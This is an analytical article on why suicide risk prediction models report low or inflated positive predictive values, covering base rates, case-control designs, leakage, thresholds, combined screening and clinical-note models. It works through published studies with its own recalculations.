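In *Redevelopment and validation of clinical risk assessment models for suicide*, Yu, Sariaslan and colleagues (2026) replaced OxMIS with separate models for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and bipolar disorder, together called OxMIS2. They built the models on Swedish data and tested them in Finland. In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested OxSATS, a related Swedish model for people who have harmed themselves, on patients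 at a hospital in Oxford.

| Model | New patients | Suicides within a year | AUC in Sweden | AUC in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OxMIS | 137,112 in Finland | 1.1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| OxMIS2, schizophrenia-spectrum disorders | 52,117 in Finland | 0.7% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| OxMIS2, bipolar disorder | 30,444 in Finland | 0.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OxSATS | 16,130 in England | 0.7% | 0.77 | 0.73 |

OxSATS ranked patients well in all four tests, but its probabilities were less reliable. It predicted about 186 deaths among the English patients (own calculation), but only 106 died by suicide. One reason was that suicide was less common among them than in the Swedish data. Another was that the English records didn't show whether patients were taking psychiatric medication, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average.

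Lagerberg and colleagues then adjusted the formula, and the predicted number of deaths matched the observed number. The adjustment doesn't change how the model ranks patients. A match was almost guaranteed because they fitted and checked the adjustment on the same patients, so the adjusted model still needs to be tested on other patients.

Both OxMIS2 models were well calibrated for most patients but overestimated the risk when they predicted more than about 3%, which applied to fewer than 2% of the Finnish patients. Yu and colleagues also report how many people above a 5% threshold clinicians would have to evaluate to find one who dies by suicide. The number was about 11 for schizophrenia-spectrum disorders and 50 for bipolar disorder, so the PPVs were about 9% and 2% (own calculation). The bipolar model had the higher AUC, but its predictions above the threshold were on average at least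 two and a half times too high, because at least 5% of those people would have died by suicide if the predictions had been right.

### Why two reviews from 2025 disagree

Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine-learning models are not accurate enough to be useful. A month later, Seyedsalehi and colleagues concluded that blanket criticism of the models' performance is not based on evidence. The two reviews include some of the same models.

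In Spittal and colleagues' data, Simon and colleagues' model for suicide deaths after mental health visits has a sensitivity of 48%, an LR+ of 11 and a PPV of 0.3%. It fails Spittal and colleagues' standard because it misses more than half of the deaths and nearly all of its flags are false positives. But Seyedsalehi and colleagues considered it one of five adequate models because it ranked new patients well and its predicted probabilities were about right for most of them.

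Both assessments are correct. Spittal and colleagues examined how often a high-risk flag would be right if clinicians divided patients into high and low risk at one threshold, while Seyedsalehi and colleagues examined whether the models' risk rankings and predicted probabilities remained accurate in new patients.

When an outcome is rare, even a very good model can be well calibrated and still have a low PPV. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 2%, a well-calibrated model gives each of them a probability of 2%, and about 98 of them will not die by suicide. A higher PPV at that threshold would mean that the model was underestimating their risk. Similarly, the OxMIS calculator caps its predictions at 5% because its developers don't trust it to identify anyone whose risk is higher.

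Each standard has a weakness. A PPV of about 78% isn't tied to any particular intervention. A model can be well calibrated and still provide very little information. One that gave every Finnish patient a 1.1% risk would predict the right number of deaths without distinguishing between any two patients. OxMIS does better, but its AUC of 0.70 is modest. Seyedsalehi and colleagues excluded studies of how models affect care, so their review can't show whether using a model helps patients.

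The reviewers' earlier work may also have influenced which measures they thought mattered most, though this doesn't make either set of numbers wrong. Seena Fazel and Thomas Fanshawe, who worked on the more favourable review, helped to develop OxMIS, the model it rates most highly. Four of the researchers behind the critical review, including Matthew Spittal and Gregory Carter, had worked on the 2017 review that advised against using risk scales to allocate treatment.

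*The ethics of probabilistic suicide risk prediction models*, a reply to an article by Cockburn and Large, argues that the critics confuse a prediction with the decision that follows it, and that their objections apply better to scarce resources and unreflective ways of allocating them. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer one of Spittal and colleagues' objections. If a service offers therapy only to the 5% of patients with the highest scores, more than half of the people who go on to harm themselves won't receive it, even if every probability is correct.

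## Why do some studies report a high positive predictive value?

Spittal and colleagues' pooled PPVs were 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm, but some studies in their data have PPVs of 60%, 83% or 97%. A few of these high values come from patients who really were at high risk. Others result from how researchers chose their sample, defined the outcome or tested the model, and one comes from a mistake about units.

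### Samples in which half the people are cases

In a case-control study, researchers choose how many people with the outcome (cases) and without it (controls) to include, so they set the sample's base rate. Of the 218 participants in Cansel's 2023 study in Turkey, 45% had come to an emergency department after attempting suicide, and the rest were healthy controls. According to Spittal and colleagues, the model had a sensitivity of 77.6%, a specificity of 87.5% and a PPV of 83.5%.

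These percentages come from 98 cases and 120 controls. The model flagged 76 of the cases and 15 of the controls, so 76 of its 91 flags were correct.

To estimate the PPV in a clinic, we keep the sensitivity and specificity but replace the base rate with the clinic's. If 2% of 10,000 patients attempt suicide, the model flags 77.6% of those 200 patients, or 155. It also flags 12.5% of the other 9,800, or 1,225. The PPV is therefore 155 out of 1,380, or 11%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the model flags 39 of the 50 patients who attempt suicide and 1,244 of the other 9,950, so the PPV is 3% (own calculations).

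The next table applies the same correction to three more case-control studies. Fernandes's 2018 study included 500 psychiatric patients in the UK, and Edgcomb's 2023 study included 600 children treated in US emergency departments. For the third, *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning* (Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin, 2017), the table shows the model for attempts a year ahead. We calculated the last two columns.

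| Study | Cases in sample | LR+ | PPV in sample | PPV at 2% base rate | PPV at 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cansel 2023 | 45% | 6.2 | 83.5% | 11% | 3.0% |
| Fernandes 2018 | 78% | 1.4 | 82.8% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Edgcomb 2023 | 47% | 10.4 | 90.3% | 18% | 5.0% |
| Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin 2017 | 63% | 2.3 | 79.9% | 4.6% | 1.2% |

Cansel's and Fernandes's models had almost the same PPV in their samples, but a flag from Cansel's model was much more informative. Flagging everyone in Fernandes's sample would have given a PPV of 78%, so Fernandes's model raised the PPV by only five percentage points.

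The correction is even simpler when the controls are a known fraction of the population. Gholi Zadeh Kharrat's 2024 study compared people who died by suicide in Quebec with a 1% random sample of the province's population, and the model's PPV was 57.8%. Each false positive in the sample represents about 100 in the population, so the PPV in the population is about 1.4% (own calculation).

### Controls who are easy to tell apart from cases

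A PPV corrected for the base rate can still be too high if the controls differ from the patients a clinic sees. Cansel's model wrongly flagged 12.5% of healthy controls. In a psychiatric clinic, the patients who don't attempt suicide often have depression, past admissions and other features that raise a score. If the model flagged 25% of them, its PPV at a 2% base rate would be 6% instead of 11% (own calculation).

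This problem also inflates the AUC, which a change in the base rate alone would not affect. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin measured the effect by comparing the same cases with two sets of controls. They started with 5,167 adults whose hospital records contained a code for self-injury. Two of the researchers read the records and judged that 3,250 of these patients had attempted suicide. The other 1,917 served as one set of controls. Most of them had had accidents or unintentional overdoses, or had injured themselves without suicidal intent or with unclear intent. Using information up to seven days before the attempt, the model distinguished the cases from these controls with an AUC of 0.84.

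The researchers then replaced these controls with 12,695 randomly chosen adult patients who had no documented suicide attempt, and the AUC rose to 0.92. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve and the two curves have equal spread, sensitivity at 95% specificity rises from 41% to 63% (own calculation). Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin had expected the improvement and treated the earlier, harder comparison as their main result.

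*Predicting suicide attempts in adolescents*, a Mental Elf commentary, describes a similar pattern in a later study by the same three researchers. They compared 974 adolescents who had attempted suicide with three control groups: 496 patients with other self-injury, 7,059 with depressive symptoms and 25,081 general hospital patients. The model was more accurate when the controls were at lower risk.

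The right control group depends on where a clinic will use the model. General hospital patients would be a fair comparison for a model that screens a whole hospital, but healthy volunteers would be a poor one for almost any clinical use. Excluding controls with a past attempt also makes the task easier than it would be in a real hospital, where many patients attempted suicide years ago but will not do so again in the prediction window.

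In Spittal and colleagues' review, the case-control studies had a higher pooled AUC for self-harm than the cohort studies (0.93 against 0.80). Their sensitivity was also much higher (82% against 46%), although their specificity was slightly lower (91% against 95%).

### Rebalanced training data

In Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review, 41 models were trained on data that had been rebalanced because the outcome was rare. Researchers can rebalance data by leaving out many of the people without the outcome, copying records of people with it, generating artificial cases that resemble the real ones (a method called SMOTE), or giving real cases more weight.

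Rebalancing multiplies the odds of the outcome in the training data, and a model trained on those data multiplies each patient's predicted odds by roughly the same factor. *Predictive structured–unstructured interactions in EHR models*, a study of suicide attempts, used one training set with 16,538 cases among 140,000 people, or 12%. The test set kept the natural proportion of cases, 1%, so the odds in training were about 13.4 times too high. Without correction, a true risk of 1% would become a predicted risk of about 12%, and a true risk of 5% would become about 41% (own calculations). Dividing the predicted odds by 13.4 would correct the predictions, but developers rarely do this.

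The inflated probabilities do not by themselves raise the PPV of the top 5% of scores, because the patients stay in roughly the same order. But a clinician who sees a predicted risk of 41% may take it to mean that 41 of every 100 such patients will attempt suicide. Rebalancing the test data as well does inflate the PPV, for the same reason as in a case-control study. Testing at the natural 1% prevalence avoided that.

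### Past attempts and current thoughts

Some studies described as prediction try to identify patients who have already attempted suicide. *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations*, a systematic review, found that 41 studies (51%) used lifetime suicide attempts as the outcome, and only 16 followed patients to see who would attempt suicide later.

*Integrating thyroid function and psychometric profiles for lifetime suicide-attempt risk stratification* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,124 patients with bipolar disorder at a hospital in Hefei, China, of whom 352 (31%) had attempted suicide at some point. A model identified these patients with an AUC of 0.962, using 20 facts about each patient, including symptom scores and thyroid tests.

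The most important predictor was suicidal ideation, which the records showed for all 352 patients with a past attempt and for 358 of the other 772. Flagging everyone with recorded ideation, without any algorithm, would therefore have given a sensitivity of 100% and a PPV of 50% (own calculation). Staff who know that a patient has attempted suicide may be more likely to ask about suicidal thoughts and record them, so recorded ideation may partly be a consequence of the outcome it was used to predict.

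The AUC was still 0.958 when Zhang, Pan and colleagues left out the 98 patients with an attempt in the previous six months. But the remaining attempts had also happened before staff measured the predictors. The researchers acknowledge that their results can't support predictions about the future, although they suggest that the model could help identify patients who need early intervention.

Models of current suicidal ideation have a similar advantage. *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of 32 studies, lists AUCs of 0.80 to 1.00 for models of ideation and 0.69 to 0.85 for models of deaths by suicide. All the ideation models with a listed AUC used surveys. If people answer survey questions about hopelessness and suicidal thoughts on the same day, a model can use the first answer to infer the second, but a clinician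 could ask about suicidal thoughts directly.

Suicidal ideation is also much more common than suicide attempts. Each year, 5.3% of US adults have serious suicidal thoughts and 0.9% attempt suicide. At those rates, a model with an LR+ of 10 would have a PPV of 36% for ideation and 8% for attempts (own calculations).

### Testing a model on data it has already seen

Researchers can estimate how much better a model performs on its training data than on new patients (its optimism) and subtract that from its training performance, but the correction may be too small. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) tested this correction in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, using a model that predicts suicide in the 90 days after a mental health visit. They built the model on 9.6 million visits from 2009 to 2014 and tested it on 3.8 million visits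 from 2015 to 2017.

One common correction method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the original data and compares how a model built on each sample performs in that sample and in the full dataset. The corrected AUC was 0.88, but the AUC on the later visits was 0.81. With the top 5% of scores flagged, the estimated sensitivity was 47%, compared with 39% on the later visits. According to Coley and colleagues, the estimates were too high because each random sample contains about 63% of the original observations, so the model is still partly tested on data used to build it. Cross-validation, which always tests on observations left out of the training data, gave an AUC estimate of 0.83.

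Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin also used the bootstrap correction with a random forest, so their AUCs may be too high as well. The size of any error is unclear, because Coley and colleagues tested only one dataset, which was much larger and had a much rarer outcome.

### Records made after the event, or timed by it

Leakage occurs when information about the outcome gets into the predictors. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* describes how this can happen with diagnostic codes. A hospital may record the same suicide attempt several times, for example at the emergency visit and again at a follow-up appointment. If researchers treat the first code as a predictor and the second as a new attempt, the model appears to predict an event that has already happened. The paper proposes using the clinical setting and the time between codes to separate new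 attempts from repeated records of old ones.

The timing of the predictors can also give a model information that a clinic would not have. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin counted back from the date of the attempt for cases and from the last recorded visit for controls. In a clinic, nobody knows whether a patient is seven days away from an attempt. In *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death following a visit*, Chen, Zhang-James and colleagues (2020) make this objection to a Danish suicide model that defined its predictors by their distance from the date of death, and conclude that clinical systems could not use it. In *Temporal bias in case-control design*, Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) treat the problem as a general obstacle to predicting the future from case-control data.

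### Visits and people

Like Simon and colleagues, many researchers count visits rather than people, so one person can contribute several true positives. Suppose a model flags ten patients at every visit they make over 90 days. Two of them make 12 visits each and attempt suicide at the end of that period. The other eight make three visits each and don't attempt suicide. The PPV is 50% if we count visits (24 of 48) but 20% if we count patients (two of ten). Counting visits can also lower the PPV if the patients who don't attempt suicide visit more often.

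Seyedsalehi and colleagues found 49 model developments and validations that used repeated observations of this kind. Of these, 24 reported only the number of visits, so readers can't make the conversion. *High dimensional predictions of suicide risk in 4.2 million US Veterans* adds that counting visits gives more weight to patients who come often and changes the AUC, which makes models hard to compare.

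### Three high values from cohort studies

Cohort studies avoid the artificial base rates of case-control studies, but three cohort studies in Spittal and colleagues' data have PPVs well above those of similar studies.

*Text Mining the EMR for Modeling and Predicting Suicidal Behavior* (Ben-Ari and Hammond, 2015) used the records of about 250,000 US veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, including the text of clinical notes. In the 82,500 veterans listed by Spittal and colleagues, the PPV was 60.4% and the LR+ was 55. The model flagged only about 1,010 veterans, of whom about 610 attempted suicide (own calculation), and missed 73% of the attempts.

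The researchers counted attempts over ten years, during which 2.7% of the veterans made one. If the attempts were spread evenly and the LR+ stayed the same, the PPV would be about 13% over one year and 4% over 90 days (own calculations). An LR+ of 55 would still be exceptional. A model that searches years of notes also needs a strict cut-off date for each patient, since a note written after an attempt could easily reveal it.

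Zhang, Wei and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.92 for this model. The F1 score is an average of PPV and sensitivity that falls closer to the lower of the two. With a sensitivity of 27%, the F1 score for attempts can't be higher than 0.43, even if every flag is correct (own calculation). The 0.92 must measure something else, so it isn't evidence that the model finds most attempts.

The PPV of 34.9% that Chen and colleagues reported in Sweden is much easier to explain. They studied 541,300 visits to psychiatric services by 126,205 patients aged 18 to 39. Spittal and colleagues list the study's sample size as 108,276, which is the number of visits in the test set, made by 25,241 patients. Unlike Simon and colleagues, Chen and colleagues kept each patient's visits together in either the training set or the test set. To avoid mistaking follow-up appointments for new attempts, they counted only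 unplanned visits for self-harm.

In the Swedish study, self-harm or suicide followed 3.7% of the test visits within 90 days, about six times the rate of suicide attempts after mental health visits in Simon and colleagues' study. The Swedish outcome included self-harm without suicidal intent and injuries of undetermined intent. The patients were also young, and many had recently harmed themselves. The researchers could rank predictors for three of the algorithms. Self-harm three to six months before the visit ranked first in two of them and second in the other.

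The Swedish model was also somewhat better at identifying risk, with an LR+ of 14 compared with about 9 for Simon and colleagues' model for attempts. But at Simon and colleagues' base rate of 0.62%, the Swedish model's PPV would be about 8% (own calculation), so most of the difference between the two models' PPVs (35% and 5.4%) comes from the base rate.

The 35% is probably a fair estimate for the outcome and patients that Chen and colleagues studied, but it is a poor guide to the risk of death. Only 95 of the test visits were followed by a recorded death from self-harm within 90 days. Even if the model had flagged all 95, deaths would have followed less than 2% of the flagged visits (own calculation).

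The remaining outlier is Coley and colleagues' model for suicide deaths. Spittal and colleagues list its PPV as 13.9%, but Coley and colleagues reported 13.9 events per 100,000 visits.

Neither unit fits the rest of their data. A suicide followed 710 of the 3,754,137 later visits, or 19 per 100,000. If the rate among flagged visits were 13.9 per 100,000, flagged visits would have a lower risk than average. That is impossible, because the model identified 39% of the deaths by flagging about 5% of visits. A suicide followed about 278 of the roughly 188,000 flagged visits, so the PPV was about 0.15%. The published 13.9 therefore appears to be a rate per 10,000 visits, or 0.14%, and the same unit fits the PPVs at the other three thresholds (own calculations).

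With a PPV of 0.14%, the LR+ is about 7, similar to that of the other models of suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The mistake also affects Spittal and colleagues' pooled results for suicide. Averaging their 12 estimates with equal weight on the log-odds scale they used gives their pooled sensitivity of 45% and specificity of 95%. Changing the specificity of Coley and colleagues' model from almost 100% to 95% lowers the average specificity to about 93% and the LR+ from about 9 to about 6 (own calculation). The models therefore probably have a smaller advantage over risk scales for predicting suicide than the published LR+ of 9.9 implies.

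### How to read a reported PPV

- Compare the PPV with the base rate in the tested sample. A PPV of 83% is unimpressive if 78% of the sample had the outcome.
- Find the base rate in the clinic that would use the model, for the same outcome and prediction window. Multiply the clinic's odds by the LR+ to get the odds after a flag.
- Check that the outcome happened after the predictors were recorded, and whether it was ideation, self-harm, a suicide attempt or death by suicide.
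- Look at who the people without the outcome were. Healthy volunteers make a model look better than the patients it would really be used on.
- Check that the researchers tested the model on new people, preferably from a later period, without rebalancing the test data.
- See whether the numbers refer to visits or people.
- Recalculate the PPV from the number of people or visits with the outcome, the sensitivity and the number of flags. If the result is very different, look for a mistake in the units or the threshold.

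## Can the positive predictive value be raised?

To raise the PPV, a clinic needs a higher LR+ or a higher base rate. It can raise the LR+ by flagging fewer patients, adding a second test or using a better model. It can raise the base rate by scoring only high-risk patients or counting outcomes over a longer period. Some of these changes raise the PPV a lot and others hardly at all, and most cause the clinic to miss more of the people who have the outcome.

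### A stricter threshold

The table shows what happens when a clinic raises the threshold. Of 100,000 mental health visits, 620 are followed by a suicide attempt within 90 days. The calculations assume an AUC of 0.85 and scores that follow two bell curves of equal spread, one for visits followed by an attempt and one for the rest (own calculations).

| Specificity | Visits flagged | True positives | Missed attempts | Sensitivity | PPV |
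|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,235 | 266 | 354 | 43% | 5% |
| 99% | 1,115 | 121 | 499 | 19% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 132 | 32 | 588 | 5% | 25% |

At the strictest threshold, staff would follow up 132 visits instead of 5,235, and one in four of those visits would precede a suicide attempt. But the model would miss 588 of the 620 attempts.

Real models perform much like this at a specificity of 99%. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) tested several models on 4.6 million mental health visits. When the 1% of visits with the highest predicted risk were flagged, the regression that Simon and colleagues had built earlier in the same seven health systems had a PPV of 10.4% and a sensitivity of 16%. The best new model had a PPV of 11.1% and a sensitivity of 18%.

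At the same threshold, the PPV was much lower for death by suicide. With the top 1% of visits flagged, the older regression had a PPV of about 0.4% and identified 15% of the deaths. A specificity of 99.9% would raise the PPV to only about 1% (own calculation).

A clinic that uses a very high threshold also relies on the highest scores, where predicted probabilities tend to be least accurate. In the top 1% of mental health visits, the older regression predicted an average attempt risk of 14.9%, but the observed rate was 10.4%.

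The US Veterans Health Administration uses an even stricter threshold in REACH VET, a programme that scores every patient once a month and asks staff to review the care of the top 0.1%. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (2025). Each month, about 6,300 of 6.3 million patients were above the threshold. On average, 3.4 of them died by suicide within 30 days, a PPV of 0.054%. The model missed 98% of the suicides. Even a perfect ranking would have had a PPV below 3%, because only about 179 patients a month died by suicide.

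For attempts and deaths together, the PPV was 5.2% and the sensitivity 14.5%. The combined rate was 170 times as high in flagged patients as in other patients, while the rate of deaths alone was 19 times as high, even though the developers built the model to predict deaths. Record-keeping may explain part of this gap. Staff watch flagged patients more closely and may record more of their attempts. An attempt that raised a patient's score may also appear again in later records.

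### A higher-risk group

A high base rate can raise the PPV considerably. About 13% of the emergency patients studied by Nock and colleagues attempted suicide within a month. The model that used health records and 20 questions had a PPV of 31% when it flagged 29% of the test sample, although its LR+ was only 2.8 (own calculation). Simon and colleagues' model for attempts after mental health visits had a higher LR+ of 9 but a PPV of only 5.4%.

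Raising the threshold helped less in this group. Flagging the 9% of patients with the highest scores gave a PPV of 40% (standard error nine percentage points) but identified only 27% of the attempts, compared with 65% at the lower threshold.

The main drawback of choosing a high-risk group is that most suicides happen outside it. *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)* describes a model for US soldiers leaving psychiatric hospital. The 5% of hospital stays with the highest predicted risk preceded 53% of the suicides in the following year. The suicide rate after those stays was 3,824 per 100,000 person-years, or nearly four deaths for every 100 soldiers followed for a year. That is very high for a model that predicts deaths, though it is based on only 68 suicides. Those 68 were 12% of the Army's suicides in the period, so the flagged stays preceded only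 about 6% of all Army suicides (own calculation).

Models also tend to rank patients less accurately within a high-risk group. When Kitchen and colleagues compared people who had died by suicide with living hospital patients, the AUC was about 0.9 overall but 0.74 among people with a history of psychiatric hospitalisation.

A higher base rate barely raises the PPV if the clinic keeps the same probability threshold, because people above a fixed threshold have similar risks whichever group they come from. Harris and colleagues looked separately at veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system, whose monthly rate of attempts and deaths was ten times the average for all patients. At the national threshold, the model's PPV for attempts and deaths was 6.8% in this group, compared with 5.2% for all patients. The higher base rate mostly meant that the model flagged more of the group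 (1.5%, compared with 0.1% of all patients) and identified more of the attempts and deaths (28%, compared with 14.5%).

Small samples can make the results for a high-risk group look better than they are. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification*, followed 602 patients with depression, aged 15 to 24, in Guangzhou, China. Thirty of them (5%) attempted suicide within 30 days of treatment. In the data used to build the model, 43% of the patients in the top tenth of scores made an attempt. At the same threshold, the PPV in the test data was 20%, or three attempts among 15 flagged patients (own calculation). The model missed the other six attempts.

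### A longer prediction window

*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* shows the effect of the window on one group of patients. The researchers used the records of 197,581 veterans who had stayed in psychiatric units. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models, on the sequence of events in the year before each discharge, then tested it on later discharges. The table shows the results for predicting death by suicide when the top 5% of scores are flagged. We calculated the last column from the PPV.

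| Window after discharge | PPV | Sensitivity | Suicides per 100 person-years among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.19% | 41% | 9.9 |
| 30 days | 0.39% | 37% | 4.7 |
| 90 days | 0.82% | 34% | 3.3 |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 45% | 3.3 |

The PPV was almost nine times higher at 180 days than at seven, but the window was 26 times longer. The PPV did not rise in proportion because the suicide rate is highest in the first days after discharge and then falls.

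A longer window therefore gives a higher PPV but is less useful for decisions about the next few days, because a 1.6% risk over six months doesn't show when the danger is greatest. The last column also suggests that, if offered to the same share of patients, a week of intensive contact straight after discharge would cover about three times as many suicides per day of care as a six-month programme.

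The accuracy of this model is uncertain because its reported results conflict. The researchers give an AUC of 0.64 for the 180-day window, but they also report that the top 20% of scores accounted for 91% of the deaths, which would require an AUC of at least 0.83 (own calculation). If 0.64 is correct, the PPV at 180 days would be about 0.45%, assuming that the scores of people who died and people who did not form two bell curves of equal spread. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes an earlier model for veterans leaving psychiatric hospital, which is a safer guide. It had an AUC of 0.74 and a PPV of 1.2% over 12 months, with the top 5% flagged.

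### A second test

A clinic can also use the model to decide whom to screen, and treat as high risk only the patients who then screen positive. Of 100,000 mental health visits, Simon and colleagues' model flags 5,000, of which 270 are followed by a suicide attempt. Suppose a clinician screens these patients with a questionnaire that has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The screen is positive at 189 of the 270 visits followed by an attempt and at 946 of the other 4,730. The PPV rises from 5.4% to 17%, and the clinic identifies 189 (30%) of the 620 visits followed by an attempt among all 100,000 (own calculations).

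The clinic could reach a PPV of 17% by raising the threshold alone, but sensitivity would fall to about 10% (own calculation, assuming an AUC of 0.85 and normally distributed scores in both groups). The screen does better because it adds information about how the patient is that day, while a higher threshold only applies the same score more strictly. The screen requires 5,000 conversations, and at 81 visits a patient who will attempt suicide screens negative. For deaths, the same screen would raise the PPV from 0.26% to only 0.9% (own calculation).

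These figures assume that the screen is as accurate among flagged patients as among everyone else. It is probably less accurate, because a history of attempts or suicidal thoughts raises a model's score and also makes a positive screen more likely. If the screen's specificity among flagged patients were 60%, the PPV would be 9% instead of 17% (own calculation).

*Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* describes a version of this arrangement for American Indian patients in an emergency department. A patient counts as at risk only if the model's score is in the top 25% (top 5% in a stricter version) and a short suicide screen is positive.

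Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, combined the two scores instead of using one test after the other. They studied 120,398 visits by 83,394 adults to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For each visit they had a score from the model that Walsh and colleagues ran on live records, and the patient's answers to the Columbia screen, usually given to a nurse. A recorded suicide attempt followed 205 visits (0.17%) within 30 days. The AUC was 0.73 for the model, 0.82 for a regression based on the screen, and up to 0.89 for the combined scores.

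The table shows the PPVs for an attempt within 30 days.

| Nominal share flagged | Model alone | Screen alone | Merged scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Top 5% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Top 1% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 3.6% to 4.1% |

The improvement in the first row is misleading. The screen's specificity there was 76%, so it actually flagged about 24% of visits, probably because many patients gave identical answers and no threshold could separate them. In the other two rows, where the flagged shares were similar, the merged scores were no better than the screen alone. They did have a substantially higher PPV than the model alone.

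A simple rule did about as well. The hospital's red category, which consisted of patients who reported suicidal intent or suicidal behaviour in the past three months, had a PPV of 3.8% and a sensitivity of 54%. The model was more useful for patients whom the screen ranked low. Of the 514 attempts within 180 days, the model's top tenth of scores included 73 that the screen's top tenth did not.

The screen may be more accurate than these results suggest, because staff were already acting on positive answers and may have prevented some attempts. The study also counted only attempts coded in Vanderbilt's records. Wilimitis and colleagues point out that researchers would still need to test the screen on patients the model had already flagged.

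### More data and better algorithms

A better model would raise the PPV without the loss of sensitivity that a stricter threshold brings. At a specificity of 99% and a base rate of 0.62%, the PPV would be 11% with an AUC of 0.85, 16% with 0.90 and 24% with 0.95 (own calculations). Recent attempts to improve the models have produced much smaller gains.

Shortreed and colleagues tested whether detailed information about timing would improve prediction. Using data on 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people, they described each patient's previous five years with about 1,500 predictors, including how often and how recently diagnoses, prescriptions and visits occurred. They used these predictors in a regression, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and a neural network, and also averaged the models' predictions. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit, the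 AUC was 0.858 for the average of all three models and 0.848 for the older regression, which used fewer than 100 predictors.

At the top 1% of scores, the new model would identify about 14 more attempts per 100,000 visits than the old one (own calculation). Some of the old model's training visits were probably in the test data, which may have slightly inflated its results, but its accuracy had hardly fallen on new visits in earlier testing. For deaths, the AUC rose from 0.823 to 0.837, but the PPV at the top 1% did not improve.

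Other researchers have used clinical notes, which may mention a bereavement or an eviction that has no diagnostic code. Dimambro, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients*, compared veterans who had died by suicide with living veterans from the same facility who had the same REACH VET percentile. This matching gave REACH VET itself an AUC of 0.50 in the sample, so any higher value reflects what the notes added.

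The researchers counted words and word pairs in the notes and measured the notes' emotional tone with standard word lists. The best AUC was 0.62 for patients in REACH VET's top 1%, 0.66 for the next 23% and 0.69 for everyone else. The PPVs can't be applied to a clinic, because the study included about five living patients for every patient who had died.

The notes improved prediction least in the high-risk tier, where a clinic is most likely to act. With an AUC of 0.62, flagging the top tenth of that tier would roughly double its PPV but miss about 80% of its suicides. The notes helped more in the lowest tier, but suicide is so rare there that flagging the top 5% would give a PPV of at most about 0.01% over a month (own calculations, assuming that scores follow one bell curve for patients who die by suicide and another for those who don't, and that the lowest tier has the average risk of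 all veterans).

Language models have not yet changed this much. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction from Clinical Notes* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on notes from a similar sample of 27,241 veterans. Each model turned a note into 768 numbers that represent its meaning in context, and a separate algorithm used those numbers to predict suicide. With text alone, the language models outperformed word counts in most comparisons, but the highest AUC was only 0.644.

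For high-risk patients, using notes from the last 30 days, the best language model had an AUC of 0.611 and word counts had an AUC of 0.604. Adding facts such as age, diagnoses and prescriptions raised the AUCs to 0.748 and 0.751, so these facts mattered more than the method of reading the notes. Since the patients had similar REACH VET scores, the improvement suggests that REACH VET does not use some of the information in ordinary records.

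These results don't show how well newer language models would do. The three models were much smaller than current ones, and the researchers used them without further training on veterans' notes. Levy and colleagues also excluded notes from the six days before each death, because staff may have written some of them after the death. This removed the notes most relevant to a decision about the next few days.

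Improvements measured in selected samples also need to be recalculated for the suicide rate in clinical practice. *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* reports that the area under the precision-recall curve rose as the researchers added diagnostic codes and social factors taken from notes. In its test samples, one in six discharges were followed by a suicide, but in the full data, 849 suicides occurred within seven days of 17.2 million discharges, or about one per 20,000.

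### Limits in the behaviour itself

The positive predictive value is hard to raise partly because suicidal behaviour is hard to foresee. Teismann and colleagues cite evidence that about 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour don't disclose them. Suicidal thoughts can also change quickly, so an accurate assessment may soon be out of date. Some people attempt suicide soon after deciding to, and 11% to 17% of those who have attempted suicide report having had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. A screen that asks about thoughts and plans would miss these attempts even if every patient answered honestly.

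In the Vanderbilt data, about 31% of the attempts within 30 days followed visits at which the patient had reported no suicidal thoughts or behaviour (own calculation). A model based on records could flag some of these patients, but records have gaps too. In Kitchen and colleagues' data, about 34.5% of the people who died by suicide did so more than a year after their last clinical encounter. No model that predicts 90 days ahead from a visit could have identified them in time.

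Teismann and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural and that better methods are unlikely to solve it. The rarity of suicide supports this conclusion for deaths, but the evidence for attempts is more mixed. Shortreed and colleagues' models had AUCs between 0.846 and 0.858 whatever the algorithm, which suggests that health records contain limited information about who will attempt suicide. Patients can supply some of what their records lack. Among Nock and colleagues' emergency patients, adding the patients' own answers to the records raised the six-month AUC by 0.14, a much larger gain than any of the new algorithms achieved.

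## Is a low positive predictive value a reason not to use a model?

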